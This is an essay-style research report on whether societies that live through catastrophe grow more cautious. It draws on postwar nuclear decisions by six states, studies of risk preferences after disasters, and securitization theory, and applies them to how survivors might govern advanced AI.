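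Evangelista's case is better on missile defence. Soviet leaders at first assumed, as most people do, that a defence against missiles is harmless. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that such defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to be sure of getting through. The Soviet participants disagreed. As late as June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin angrily defended the right to protect his cities. Over the next few years, Soviet scientists who had attended Pugwash meetings came to accept the American argument and repeated it at home. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two small defensive sites.

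The Soviet position changed after contact with the scientists and adopted their reasoning, which is stronger evidence of their influence than timing alone. Sceptics answer that the Soviet government had strong reasons of its own. Its defence system around Moscow worked badly, the Americans had begun to build a more advanced one, and a treaty would stop a contest that Moscow expected to lose. The American programme had also barely survived a Senate vote in 1969. The most plausible account is that the scientists explained why a limit on defence could serve both sides, and that the governments listened because they had money troubles. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

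The staff of the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee were also suspicious of Pugwash, and in 1961 they published an analysis that presented the conferences as an instrument of Soviet propaganda. That was unfair to most of the Western participants, but the Soviet delegates could not publicly contradict their government, which often found their frank remarks useful. In 1995 the Nobel committee split its peace prize equally between Rotblat and Pugwash for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms. The prize is evidence of their reputation, but it does not show how much they contributed to any particular treaty.

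Pugwash set up a study group on biological weapons in the late 1950s, and in the 1960s its members carried out trial inspections of laboratories in several European countries to see whether verification was practical. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who took part in Pugwash meetings, supplied arguments to the White House before President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. Nixon's advisers had also concluded that the weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear ones, which made them easy to give up. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 without the inspections that the study group had tried to make workable. Soon afterwards the Soviet Union expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people.

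## Why did states that suffered in the same war reach opposite conclusions about nuclear weapons?

Scientists could only advise on the bomb. Governments decided whether to build it, and several of them led countries that had suffered far more than the United States in the Second World War. About 27 million Soviet citizens died. Germany lost perhaps 7 million people, Japan about 3 million, France around 600,000 and Britain around 450,000. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered six million Jews in the Holocaust, and survivors helped build the state of Israel after 1948. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and Israel acquired nuclear weapons, while Japan and West Germany did not, so suffering did not reliably make states wary of them.

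Poland lost a larger share of its people than any of the six and never built a bomb, but it had no choice under Soviet control, so it does not count as a cautious state.

### The Soviet Union and Britain

The Soviet project began before Hiroshima. *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (Soviet State Defense Committee, 1942), a decree issued by Stalin's war cabinet on 28 September 1942, ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume its research on fission and report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Hiroshima made the work urgent. Two weeks after the bombing, on 20 August 1945, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) set up a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief. Two of its nine members, Igor Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were physicists, and the rest were officials and managers. No outside body could interfere in the work or ask about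 it without special permission. Beria also took charge of spying on foreign bomb projects.

The decree contains orders but no reasons. The usual source for Stalin's thinking is a second-hand account, in which he told Kurchatov that month that Hiroshima had shaken the world and destroyed the balance of power. This fits his view that the war showed that weak countries get beaten. In 1931 he had told factory managers that others had always beaten Russia because it was backward, and that it had ten years to catch up. Germany invaded ten years later. In February 1946 he credited the victory to the industry built in the 1930s and promised that Soviet scientists would soon overtake those abroad.

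But Stalin had many other reasons to want the bomb. The Americans had it and were becoming rivals, and no Soviet voter or newspaper could object. A Soviet Union that had lost far fewer people would probably have built it too. The losses also did not make the programme careful. From 1949 its first plutonium plant, in the Urals, poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. Kapitsa left the Special Committee within months, but over a quarrel with Beria about how to run the project, not over the bomb itself.

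The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, at first drew two lessons. According to The National Archives' *'Only a bold course can save civilisation'*, he sent his colleagues a memorandum on 28 August 1945 that held Britain and the United States responsible as never before for the future of the human race. He thought the bomb had made it essential to end war altogether, and he pressed Truman for international control. But Kamm's *The rationale for keeping the bomb has changed over the decades* quotes another passage from the same memorandum, which says the answer to an atomic bomb on London was "an atomic bomb on another great city". Attlee added that some people had recognised before the war that bombing could only be answered by bombing, so this view predated the Blitz, which confirmed it for him.

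In July 1946 a committee under the scientist Henry Tizard estimated that 30 to 120 Soviet bombs would make Britain collapse without an invasion, while Britain and the United States together would need several hundred to do the same to the Soviet Union. The following month the US Atomic Energy Act cut Britain off from the American work it had helped to start. On 8 January 1947 a handful of ministers agreed to build a British bomb in special secrecy. *What's the Context?* (2022), a post on the British government's history blog, notes that the ministers responsible for spending were not present. Britain could not afford the project, NATO was more than two years away, and nobody knew whether the Americans would stay in Europe.

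The Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". In *The Nuclear Certificate*, the historian Peter Hennessy places the remark at a meeting in October 1946. It does not appear in the minutes, but an official who was there repeated it on television 36 years later. In his *Introduction* to Hennessy's collection of cabinet papers, Sir Michael Quinlan lists prestige, a place in disarmament talks and influence over Washington among Britain's reasons. He found few references to morality. The memory of the Blitz was one motive among many, and by the 1950s it was hardly the main one.

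### France and Israel

France's trauma was its defeat by Germany in six weeks in 1940. CIENS's *The trauma of 1940 at the heart of the French nuclear fact* summarises a June 2026 round table at which the historian Frédéric Gloriant argued that French leaders saw the bomb as a way to erase that defeat. It gave them an advantage over Germany that did not depend on Britain or America, and he thinks this helped the French and Germans become friends.

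In *Discours de Charles de Gaulle devant l'Ecole militaire de Saint-Cyr* (1959), President Charles de Gaulle told officer cadets on 3 November that every invasion and national disaster in French history had brought down the regime of the day. He argued that a government would lose its reason to exist if it handed the country's defence to others, so France needed its own striking force built around atomic weapons. He was willing to make or buy the weapons, provided they belonged to France.

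The speech explains the policy better than the decision to build the bomb, since the first French test was only three months away. De Gaulle had founded the atomic energy commission in October 1945, but according to Theatrum Belli's *13 février 1960, la France entre dans le cercle des puissances nucléaires*, the military project took shape only in 1954, when Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France authorised it. That year France lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam and faced the rearmament of West Germany. In 1956 American and Soviet pressure forced it to withdraw from the Suez Canal. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Postwar France*, the historian Avner Cohen treats Suez and Dien Bien Phu as causes of the decision. Gloriant's claim is still plausible, because these later humiliations must have hurt more in a country that remembered 1940. But the memory of 1940 was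 just as fresh in 1946, when France was not building a bomb.

Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the prominent physicist who produced France's first reactor, had drawn the opposite lesson. He opposed military work and promoted the Stockholm Appeal, a petition to ban nuclear weapons. He was also a Communist. The commission dismissed him in 1950, as Voices of the Manhattan Project's *An Introduction to French Nuclear History* recounts, before France decided to build nuclear weapons. His dismissal was another selection effect, similar to Oppenheimer's removal four years later.

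Israel did not exist during the war, but the Holocaust shaped its founders' views on nuclear weapons. Ernst David Bergmann, the first chairman of its atomic energy commission, thought a bomb would ensure that Jews would never again "be led as lambs to the slaughter", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Israeli Nuclear Program* (2018). Cohen (2008), in *Israel*, writes that Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion concluded from the Holocaust that a small country without a great-power ally must provide its own insurance. Israel had fewer people, less land and fewer resources than its neighbours, so Ben-Gurion looked to science to make up the difference. France began building Israel a reactor at Dimona in 1957.

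Cohen finds that the same memory also led a small group of Israeli intellectuals to the opposite conclusion. In the early 1960s they opposed Israel's nuclear project because they expected Arab states to respond with bombs of their own. A few bombs could destroy Israel, whereas its larger neighbours might survive, so a weapon meant to prevent a second Holocaust could make one possible. Ben-Gurion's side never refuted this argument. The group faded after the 1967 war, but Cohen thinks its reasoning helps to explain Israel's restraint. Ben-Gurion's successor, Levi Eshkol, let the scientists finish their research but forbade a full test. Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons. During the 1973 war, according to an aide, Prime Minister Golda Meir rejected her defence minister's proposal for a nuclear demonstration.

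Israel's secrecy also suited the United States, which agreed in 1969 to tolerate an Israeli bomb as long as Israel kept it secret. Cohen concedes that much of this history is tentative because the archives are closed. Shlomo Aronson, in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Holocaust and Israel's Domestic, Foreign and Security Policy*, warns against using the Holocaust to explain every Israeli decision, since Ben-Gurion's government did not treat Egypt as a second Nazi Germany.

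### Japan

Japan, the only one of the six that had been attacked with nuclear weapons, is the strongest case for the idea that suffering teaches care. It had run two small bomb projects during the war. But the movement against the bomb did not follow directly from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The American occupation, which lasted until 1952, censored reports of the bombs' effects, and many hibakusha (survivors of the bombings) hid their past for fear of losing jobs or marriages. The public mood changed in 1954, after a hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing crew. Housewives in Tokyo started a petition that gathered more than 30 million signatures. In August 1956, eleven years after the bombings, survivors founded a national organisation, Nihon Hidankyo.

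Members of Nihon Hidankyo, the survivors' organization, spent decades describing what had happened to them to schoolchildren, foreign governments and the United Nations. They called for the abolition of nuclear weapons and asked the Japanese state to compensate the victims, since it had started the war. The organization received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024 for showing through testimony that nobody must ever use nuclear weapons again. The survivors blamed the weapon, but many also blamed their own government.

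Prime ministers had to take this feeling into account and did not always share it. In December 1964, two months after China's first nuclear test, Eisaku Satō privately told the American ambassador that if others had nuclear weapons, it was only common sense for Japan to have them too. President Johnson assured him the following month that the United States would defend Japan. In December 1967 Satō announced the three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or let anyone bring them in. Weeks later he presented them as part of a policy that also relied on American nuclear protection.

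Meanwhile a research office attached to the cabinet had asked a group of scholars whether Japan should build a bomb. In secret reports finished in 1968 and 1970, they concluded that Japan could make a few plutonium weapons but advised against it, largely on practical grounds. A programme would be expensive, isolate the country and lack public support, and Japan's crowded cities would remain an easy target. In November 1969 Satō signed a secret minute with Nixon that would let American forces bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa in an emergency. He received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974, partly for the principles, and the minute became public in 2009.

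Japan also kept the means to change its mind. At the end of 2024 it owned about 44 tonnes of plutonium, separated from spent reactor fuel for reuse. Nearly 9 tonnes were in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the domestic stock alone would be enough for about 1,000. International inspectors monitor it, and there is no sign of a weapons programme. But a state determined never to build a bomb would have had little reason to tolerate such a stock once its plans for using the fuel had stalled.

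### West Germany

The Allies limited West Germany's choice about nuclear weapons before it could decide for itself. In October 1954, in return for being allowed to rearm and join NATO, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. According to a French report quoted in the Indian Defence Review, France could not stop German rearmament, but it could compensate by building a nuclear force while the agreements denied Germany the same right.

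Adenauer's main lesson from the war was that Germany must never again stand alone between East and West. That lesson neither favored nor ruled out nuclear weapons, and he was willing to have them. In April 1957 he described tactical nuclear weapons as a further development of artillery, and his government held secret talks with France and Italy about producing warheads together, until de Gaulle ended them in 1958. Eighteen leading physicists, several of whom had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project, replied to the artillery remark within days. They declared that they would take no part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons. They also argued that a small country protects itself best by giving them up, as critics of nuclear weapons in Israel would a few years later. Large protests followed in West Germany, but in March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with weapons that could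 carry American warheads.

West Germany fully renounced nuclear weapons only in November 1969, when Willy Brandt's government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and conservatives delayed ratification until 1975. The country kept the protection of American nuclear weapons, which by then had been on German soil for two decades. German aircraft were ready to deliver some of them in a war.

### What six cases can show

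| State | Share of population killed in the war | American nuclear protection when it decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | about 14% | no | built the bomb |
| Britain | about 1% | not assured in 1947 | built the bomb |
| France | about 1.5% | yes, through NATO | built the bomb |
| Israel | not yet a state | no | built the bomb |
| Japan | about 4% | yes | held back |
| West Germany | about 9% (all Germany) | yes | held back |

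The amount a state suffered does not predict whether it built nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union lost the largest share of its people and Britain the smallest, and both built bombs. Sweden, which stayed neutral and suffered very little, spent about twenty years preparing the option of a bomb before giving it up in the 1960s. American protection is a better predictor, but France built a bomb despite having it.

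Another explanation fits all six cases. Japan and West Germany lost the war, and the Allies who occupied them wrote or shaped the rules under which they regained their independence. But with so few cases, a perfect fit is weak evidence. There are 15 ways to pick two states out of six, so if a historian tried ten unrelated explanations that each singled out two states at random, the chance that at least one would pick exactly Japan and West Germany is 1 − (14/15)¹⁰, or about 50 percent. Defeat and occupation are more plausible than a random guess, but they came together with American troops, lost armies, new constitutions and a public tired of war, and six cases are too few to separate the effects of these.

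Changes within a single country are more informative than differences between countries, because the memory of the war stays roughly the same while other things change. Satō moved from talk of a Japanese bomb to the three non-nuclear principles after receiving an American guarantee. Attlee moved from supporting international control to pursuing a British bomb as the United States ended its cooperation. Neither man had a new war to learn from, so both changes look like responses to new circumstances, although Satō also faced voters who would have punished him for choosing the bomb.

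Brian Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that war speeds up dangerous technology. He relies on a list of states that pursued the bomb, which can't show how often conflict ends in restraint. Japan and West Germany were both on the front line of the Cold War, yet neither built nuclear weapons.

Leaders' beliefs about what had gone wrong still seem to matter. Stalin, de Gaulle and Ben-Gurion blamed weakness, which a powerful weapon would obviously remedy, while the hibakusha blamed the weapon and wanted to get rid of it. This difference explains which way each country's argument went better than the number of dead does. But the explanation is imperfect because leaders choose which lessons to cite. Attlee blamed both weakness and the weapon, and Israelis used the same memory to argue for and against the bomb.

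Most of these leaders also did not blame the bomb, since armies, ordinary bombers and death camps had done the harm to their people. They saw the bomb as a new technology that could prevent a repetition. Survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic would probably see advanced AI in much the same way, unless AI had plainly helped to cause the catastrophe. Their position would be closer to France's in 1945 than to Hiroshima's, which makes Japan a less encouraging precedent than it first appears.

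### The debates of 2025 and 2026

Japan is now debating the third principle, the ban on letting nuclear weapons into the country. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who took office in October 2025, had long wanted to revise it. According to Blueconomy's *Giappone, il governo accelera sulla revisione dei principi non nucleari*, she considers it unrealistic for a country that relies on American nuclear weapons. A photograph in *Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording* (Sun, 2026) shows Nihon Hidankyo and several unions protesting outside parliament on 21 November 2025. The article, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes the review as a plan to dismantle Japan's restraint, a claim that goes beyond the evidence.

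In June 2026 the junior coalition party asked for a "realistic review" of the ban, and from July the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, called for debate "without taboo", according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). In October Takaichi told parliament that Japan still upheld the principles but that their wording in its security documents was open to discussion. Jiji Press reported in *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) that the government was considering an exception for emergencies. Officials were drawing on a 2010 remark by Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister, that a government might one day have to let an American ship carrying nuclear weapons into port and answer to the public for it. Ministers may also delete the reference to the principles from the preamble to the arms export rules, according to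 UA.News' *Japan considers removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms transfer rules*. A former minister from Takaichi's party objected that the reference had never hindered exports and that removing it could do more harm than good. The government planned to decide by the end of 2026.

In Germany, Friedrich Merz called for talks with France and Britain about nuclear protection shortly before he won the February 2025 election. A year later, as chancellor, he told the Munich Security Conference that he had begun confidential talks with President Emmanuel Macron on a European deterrent, and that Germany would keep its treaty obligations.

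Doubts about American protection underlie both debates, which supports the view that much of the restraint had depended on that protection. Memory of the war still limits both governments, since neither has proposed a bomb of its own. But fewer than 100,000 hibakusha, the survivors of the atomic bombings, are alive, and their average age is over 86.

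## Do people who live through a disaster take fewer risks afterwards?

Historians cannot test whether the war changed Attlee's or Szilard's willingness to take risks, but economists have run such tests on thousands of people who lived through floods, earthquakes, riots and civil wars. They mostly look for an attitude effect, and they measure people's general willingness to take risks, not their view of any one technology. They disagree about whether disaster makes people more careful, and there are well-designed studies on both sides.

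### How researchers measure it

The simplest way to measure people's willingness to take risks is to offer them gambles. In October 2008, Cameron and Shah had about 1,550 villagers in East Java, Indonesia, each choose one of six gambles (*Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters*, 2013). The experimenter hid a blue marble in one hand and a yellow marble in the other, and the player picked a hand to determine the payout. The safest gamble paid a day's wage whichever marble came up. The riskiest paid four days' wages or nothing. People who accept a lower average payout for more certainty are risk-averse, and the more they give up, the more risk-averse they are.

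Other researchers use imaginary money, which lets them question more people, or study what people do with their own money. Gambles with stated odds make it easier to tell whether people's taste for risk has changed or only their expectations. A woman who sells her shares after a crash may have lost her taste for risk, or she may expect another crash. If she also turns down a coin toss that she would have accepted a year earlier, her taste for risk has probably changed, because the odds of a coin toss are the same as before.

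It is hard to find the right people to compare survivors with, because a disaster can change who lives in a place. Suppose a town has 100 people, half of them cautious and half bold, and 20 of the cautious people move away after a flood. The share of bold people rises from 50 to 62.5 percent, although nobody has changed. Deaths can distort the comparison in the same way. Economists have to correct for these differences to learn how a disaster affects a person, but a forecast of how survivors would handle AI has to include them, because the people who remain would make the decisions, however they came to be cautious or bold.

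### Studies that found more caution

Cameron and Shah compared villages that had suffered a flood or earthquake in the previous three years with villages that had not. Overall, 17 percent of players chose one of the two riskiest gambles. People in the villages hit by a disaster were 7 percentage points (41 percent) less likely to do so. Migration probably does not explain the difference, because most of these villagers live where their families have long lived, and the disasters did not make them noticeably more likely to leave. But only about a dozen of the 120 villages had suffered a recent disaster, and none of those dozen reported a death.

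In Kenya, the violence that followed the election of December 2007 interrupted a survey of more than 5,000 young people, which made it possible to compare those who answered before it with those who answered after. Jakiela and Ozier (2019), in *The Impact of Violence on Individual Risk Preferences*, found that the share who gave extremely risk-averse answers rose by more than 80 percent immediately after the crisis. A rise from 10 to 18 percent of people, for example, would be an 80 percent increase. The result held when they used the random order in which the survey team had scheduled the interviews. The violence had no detectable harmful effect on the young people's job prospects or wages, so lost income is unlikely to explain the result.

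In *Violence and Risk Preference*, Callen, Isaqzadeh and colleagues (2014) had people in Afghanistan choose between gambles and compared their choices with military records of where violence had taken place. They asked participants to recall frightening experiences before choosing. Violence and recalled fear together strengthened people's preference for certainty, that is, they gave up more than standard theory predicts to get a guaranteed outcome instead of a very likely one. If this is right, survivors' caution may depend partly on whether something has just reminded them of the danger.

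Ferdinand Vieider disputed the finding in a 2018 comment on *Violence and Risk Preference*. Researchers often give people a list of choices and note the point at which they switch from the safe option to the risky one. If the sensible switching point is near one end of the list, people who answer carelessly will tend to switch closer to the middle, and a researcher can mistake their carelessness for a preference. Vieider designed lists to distinguish the two, and his results suggested that people were choosing at random. Frightened people in Afghanistan may therefore have been answering less consistently rather than trying harder to avoid risk.

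The longest record is of ordinary investors. Malmendier and Nagel (2009), in *Depression Babies*, used about four decades of surveys of American households. For each household, they calculated the average stock market return over its members' lifetime, giving more weight to recent years. *Depression Babies* reports that people who had lived through low returns were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own shares and more pessimistic about future returns. For example, few young households bought shares in the early 1980s, having mostly known the disappointing markets of the 1970s. Similarly, people who had lived through low bond returns avoided bonds. Investors thus seem to have grown wary of the particular investment that had cost them money, which leaves open whether worry spreads from one danger to another.

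### Studies that found more risk-taking

Eckel, El-Gamal and Wilson (2009), in *Risk loving after the storm*, offered gambles to people who had evacuated to Houston after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. They tested one group shortly after it arrived, another a year later, and Houston residents of similar backgrounds. The first group was strongly inclined to take risks. Women usually choose safer gambles than men in such experiments, but the women in this group were significantly more inclined to gamble. Eckel and colleagues attribute the result to the stress and negative emotions that followed the storm. The evacuees tested a year later were different people, so some of the difference between the two groups could come from who was still in Houston.

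Voors, Nillesen and colleagues, in *Violent Conflict and Behavior*, ran experiments in 35 rural communities in Burundi after the civil war of 1993 to 2005. People who had experienced more violence took more risks. They were also more generous to their neighbours and more likely to choose a smaller sum soon over a larger one later.

Impatience matters for AI because caution usually requires a sacrifice now to prevent harm later. Suppose a safety measure requires a sacrifice of one unit today to prevent a loss in ten years. Someone who discounts the future at 5 percent a year would find it worthwhile if the loss exceeded 1.6 units, but at 20 percent the loss would have to exceed 6.2 units. These rates are invented, but they show how people could become less careful even if their attitude to risk stayed the same. Survivors' generosity is encouraging only up to a point, since people can be kind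 to neighbours and hostile to outsiders.

The Japanese evidence is the best designed of the three because it covers the same people before and after the disaster. *Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2015) uses a national survey that asked 3,221 people how much they would pay for a ticket with an even chance of winning 100,000 yen, about $1,000. The survey asked this a month or two before the earthquake of March 2011 and again ten or eleven months after it. Where the shaking was stronger, men became more willing to take risks. A tenfold increase in ground acceleration lowered their measured risk aversion by 5.3 percent, about half the gap between men and women before the earthquake. Men in the hardest-hit places also gambled and drank more. Women sometimes became less willing to take risks, but that result was unreliable.

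When Hanaoka and colleagues analysed only the answers from after the earthquake, as most other researchers have had to do, the effect on men disappeared. Cautious people had already tended to live in places with a lower estimated risk of a catastrophic earthquake, which distorted the comparison. This weakens every study that compares survivors with other people only afterwards, including those from Java and Burundi. But the Japanese sample included very few places that the tsunami had flooded and none of the 11 municipalities directly affected by the Fukushima nuclear accident. Its results therefore describe men whom the earthquake had frightened, few of whom had probably lost a home or a relative.

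### Leaders who grew up with disaster

Most people in these studies had little say over anything dangerous. In *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017) instead studied 1,508 American-born chief executives who ran large listed companies between 1992 and 2012. For each executive, they calculated the average share of the birth county's population that died in natural disasters each year when the executive was between 5 and 15 years old. About 30 percent of the executives came from counties with no such deaths in those years. They put the tenth with the highest death rates in an "extreme" group and the rest in a middle group.

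The researchers then compared how the companies behaved, allowing for each executive's year and state of birth, the usual disaster risk in the county, and lasting differences between companies. The table shows changes in percentage points, relative to executives who grew up with no disaster deaths.

| Company behaviour | Average | Some deaths in childhood | Extreme deaths in childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
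| Debt as a share of assets | 25% | +3.3 | −3.5 |
| Cash as a share of assets | about 11% | −1.2 | +2.2 |
| Chance of attempting an acquisition in a year | 30% | +6.1 | −8.1 |
| Yearly volatility of the share price | 35% | +3.7 | −3.6 |

Executives who had seen some deaths in disasters ran riskier companies than those who had seen none, while executives who had seen the worst disasters ran safer ones. Bernile and colleagues suggest that the first group had learned that disasters are survivable, and the last group had learned how bad they can be. The risk-takers' companies were also more likely to go bankrupt, and investors reacted worse to their acquisitions, so their boldness does not look like better judgement.

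Birth county is an imperfect measure of where an executive grew up, since some must have moved away as children. The researchers gave each executive a random birth county, repeated the exercise 500 times and found no effect beyond what chance would produce, so the real counties evidently carry some information. They also compared executives from counties that had suffered a major disaster with others who had grown up less than 100 miles away at the same time. The executives from the disaster counties again ran safer companies.

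Bernile and colleagues found it harder to rule out that boards choose executives to suit their plans. In 41 changes of chief executive where the departure itself was probably not a reaction to the company's situation, the company's risk-taking tended to move toward the newcomer's type. But the board had still picked the newcomer, so it is uncertain whether disasters caused the companies' behaviour. The board's choice also shows how a selection effect can work in peaceful times. In their 2016 summary for a general audience, they advise boards to consider candidates' early experiences when judging whether their attitudes suit the company.

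Risk-taking peaked where disasters had killed roughly 0.05 percent of the county's population a year, or five people in 10,000. A war that killed a tenth of a country's population would average 1 percent a year over the same ten-year window, 20 times as much. If the pattern holds at death rates this high, which are beyond almost anything in the data, children who grew up in that country would fall far inside the cautious range. But children in a country that escaped the bombs, and knew the war mainly through food shortages and the news, might resemble the middle group, who took the most risks. Those countries would also have the most intact laboratories and data centres.

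Going by the figures for debt, the two tendencies would cancel out if about 49 percent of future leaders had seen extreme deaths and the rest had seen some deaths. If a smaller share had seen extreme deaths, the average leader would be bolder than one who had grown up in safety. This calculation assumes that leaders who borrow more would also take more risks with AI, which is doubtful. The study covers childhood, so it applies best to a long interruption, when people who were children during the catastrophe would be in charge.

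Experiments on near misses suggest that adults can react like the middle group. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, and only the outcome differed. When luck alone had saved the mission, people rated the manager about as highly as after a plain success, and more highly than after a failure. People who knew about earlier near misses were also more willing to take the risky option in a later task. In 2012, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin reported that a near miss made people more careful if the description stressed how close the harm had come. The effect of a warning event therefore depends on how people interpret it, and survivors might remember either that civilisation almost ended or that it held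 up better than pessimists had predicted.

### Why one shock can have opposite effects

Living through a disaster may make people more cautious by changing their beliefs about how likely and how severe the next one will be. In East Java, villagers who had recently been through a flood put the chance of another within a year at about 43 percent, compared with 12 percent for everyone else. The true figure was about 3 percent. They also expected the next flood to be worse. Cameron and Shah think that people who see the world as more dangerous take fewer additional risks. Economists call a danger that people cannot avoid "background risk". For example, a farmer who expects to lose his house to a flood has a good reason not to risk his savings on a new crop.

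Theory does not guarantee that people will take fewer risks after a disaster. Psychologists have found that people notice a change less when the starting level is high, so one more small risk may hardly seem to matter to someone who already faces great danger. Cameron and Shah's evidence suggests that villagers did take fewer risks, but the disasters they studied were mild.

People's beliefs about risk can also change while their taste for it stays the same. *Risk Preferences at the Time of COVID-19* (Angrisani, Cipriani and colleagues, 2020) compared experiments with professional traders and students from before and during the outbreak. On average, neither group's taste for risk had changed. The researchers concluded that investors had demanded more compensation for holding risky assets because they expected worse outcomes. The study was done early in the pandemic, and its participants had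 not survived anything like the Black Death, but it suggests that frightened behaviour may not reflect a lasting change in character.

Another explanation is the emotions people feel. Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, studied 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and prompted some to feel afraid and others to feel angry. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. Men's estimates were less pessimistic than women's, and differences in emotion accounted for most of the gap, which may help to explain the Japanese results. A pandemic with no obvious culprit would probably leave more fear than anger, while a nuclear war would leave a lot of both.

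Loss can also make people gamble. Someone who has lost $1,000 at cards often tries to win it back with a larger bet than he would have considered at the start of the evening. Hanaoka and colleagues mention a suggestion by the economist Alex Imas that studies of disasters may conflict because people respond differently to paper losses, which they still hope to reverse, and realized losses, which they have accepted as final. In his experiments, people took more risk after paper losses and less after realized ones. If governments behave similarly, a country that had accepted its reduced position might be careful with AI, while one that hoped to recover lost territory or status might see AI as its last chance to do so.

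### How large the effects are and how long they last

The studies show no general rule about whether people take more or fewer risks after a disaster. The two studies with the best protection against misleading comparisons, from Kenya and Japan, found opposite effects. Severity may explain part of the disagreement, as it does among the chief executives, but the people in Burundi had lived through a terrible war and took more risks, which fits that explanation poorly.

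Disasters have a noticeable but moderate effect on risk-taking. A disaster moved 7 in every 100 Javanese villagers away from the riskiest gambles, and even the strongest shaking in Japan changed men's attitudes to risk only moderately. Differences between individuals remained much larger, so a change in who holds power could easily outweigh a change in the average survivor's attitude to risk.

How long these changes last varies greatly. The evacuees' unusual appetite for risk had disappeared in the sample from a year later. Cameron and Shah estimated that the East Java villagers' caution in the gambles and their exaggerated expectations of another flood both lasted about five years. Hanaoka and colleagues reported in 2018 that Japanese men were still more willing to take risks five years after the earthquake, with almost no decline. Malmendier and Nagel found that early losses still had some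 effect several decades later, though recent experience counted for more.

Precautions that people have to renew tend to fade sooner. According to Cameron and Shah, the economist Justin Gallagher found that purchases of flood insurance in the United States jumped shortly after a flood and returned to normal within ten years. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), Gallagher reports that people who had not been flooded but lived in the same television market also bought more insurance, at about a third of the rate. He thinks forgetting explains the decline better than a sensible reassessment of the risk does.

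Managers' caution can fade quickly. In *Do Managers Overreact to Salient Risks?* (2017), Olivier Dessaint and Adrien Matray found that companies near, but outside, an area struck by a hurricane built up their cash reserves and then let them fall again, although their own risk had never changed. Laws and institutions can last longer. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act less than a year after Hiroshima, and the commission it created lasted until the 1970s. Survivors who wanted to slow AI would have the best chance if they wrote their rules early, while people still thought about the catastrophe every day, but emergency powers would also be strongest then.

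### Why small gambles say little about AI

People's choices in experimental gambles do predict some of their real decisions. In East Java, villagers who chose the riskier gambles were more likely to start a business or change jobs over the next two years. In Kenya, choices in the gambles predicted who moved and who became an entrepreneur. People make these decisions about their own lives, can roughly judge the odds, and nearly always have a safe alternative, such as keeping their old job.

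A government deciding whether to finish a powerful AI system has no such alternative if it believes a rival will finish first. It is also risking other people's lives, usually decides by committee, and cannot know the odds. In the laboratory race run by Fernández Domingos and Han, people's measured willingness to take risks did not predict whether they chose the unsafe path, but their opponent's behaviour did.

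A calculation shows how much the two kinds of decision can differ. Suppose a leader in peacetime puts the chance of a devastating war in the next decade at 2 percent. Her advisers propose an AI project that would cut that chance by a quarter, to 1.5 percent, but has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster itself. Accepting it would raise the total chance of disaster from 2 to about 6.4 percent, so she refuses.

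Now suppose that a war has happened, and her successor puts the chance of another at 40 percent. The same project would again reduce the chance of war by a quarter, to 30 percent, and still has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The total danger would fall from 40 to 33.5 percent, so he accepts. He may do so even if he dislikes risk more than she did and believes just as firmly that AI is dangerous. The Javanese villagers turned down a bet because they overestimated the chance of another flood. If he overestimates the chance of another war as badly, his mistake would lead him to accept the project's risk.

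## Do governments accept more danger from technology in an emergency?

The leader in that example accepted a dangerous project because he feared another war more. In most countries, safety inspectors, judges and a parliament that controls the budget could still stop him. In an emergency, leaders can often bypass these checks, and political scientists have a theory of how they win permission to do so.

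### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. As *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) summarises their account, an issue becomes a security issue when someone successfully presents it as a threat to survival that calls for extraordinary measures, and security is not an objective condition.

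Suppose that two years after a pandemic, a president tells her parliament that a hostile state is about to finish an AI that could design a worse virus, and that the nation will not survive unless its own AI is ready sooner. Her office gives her claim more authority than a newspaper columnist's would have. If the members believe her, she can ask for something they would have refused before the pandemic, such as permission to skip the independent tests that the law requires for every new system. Buzan and his colleagues call the speech a securitizing move. The president has securitized the issue only if her audience, the parliament, accepts her claim.

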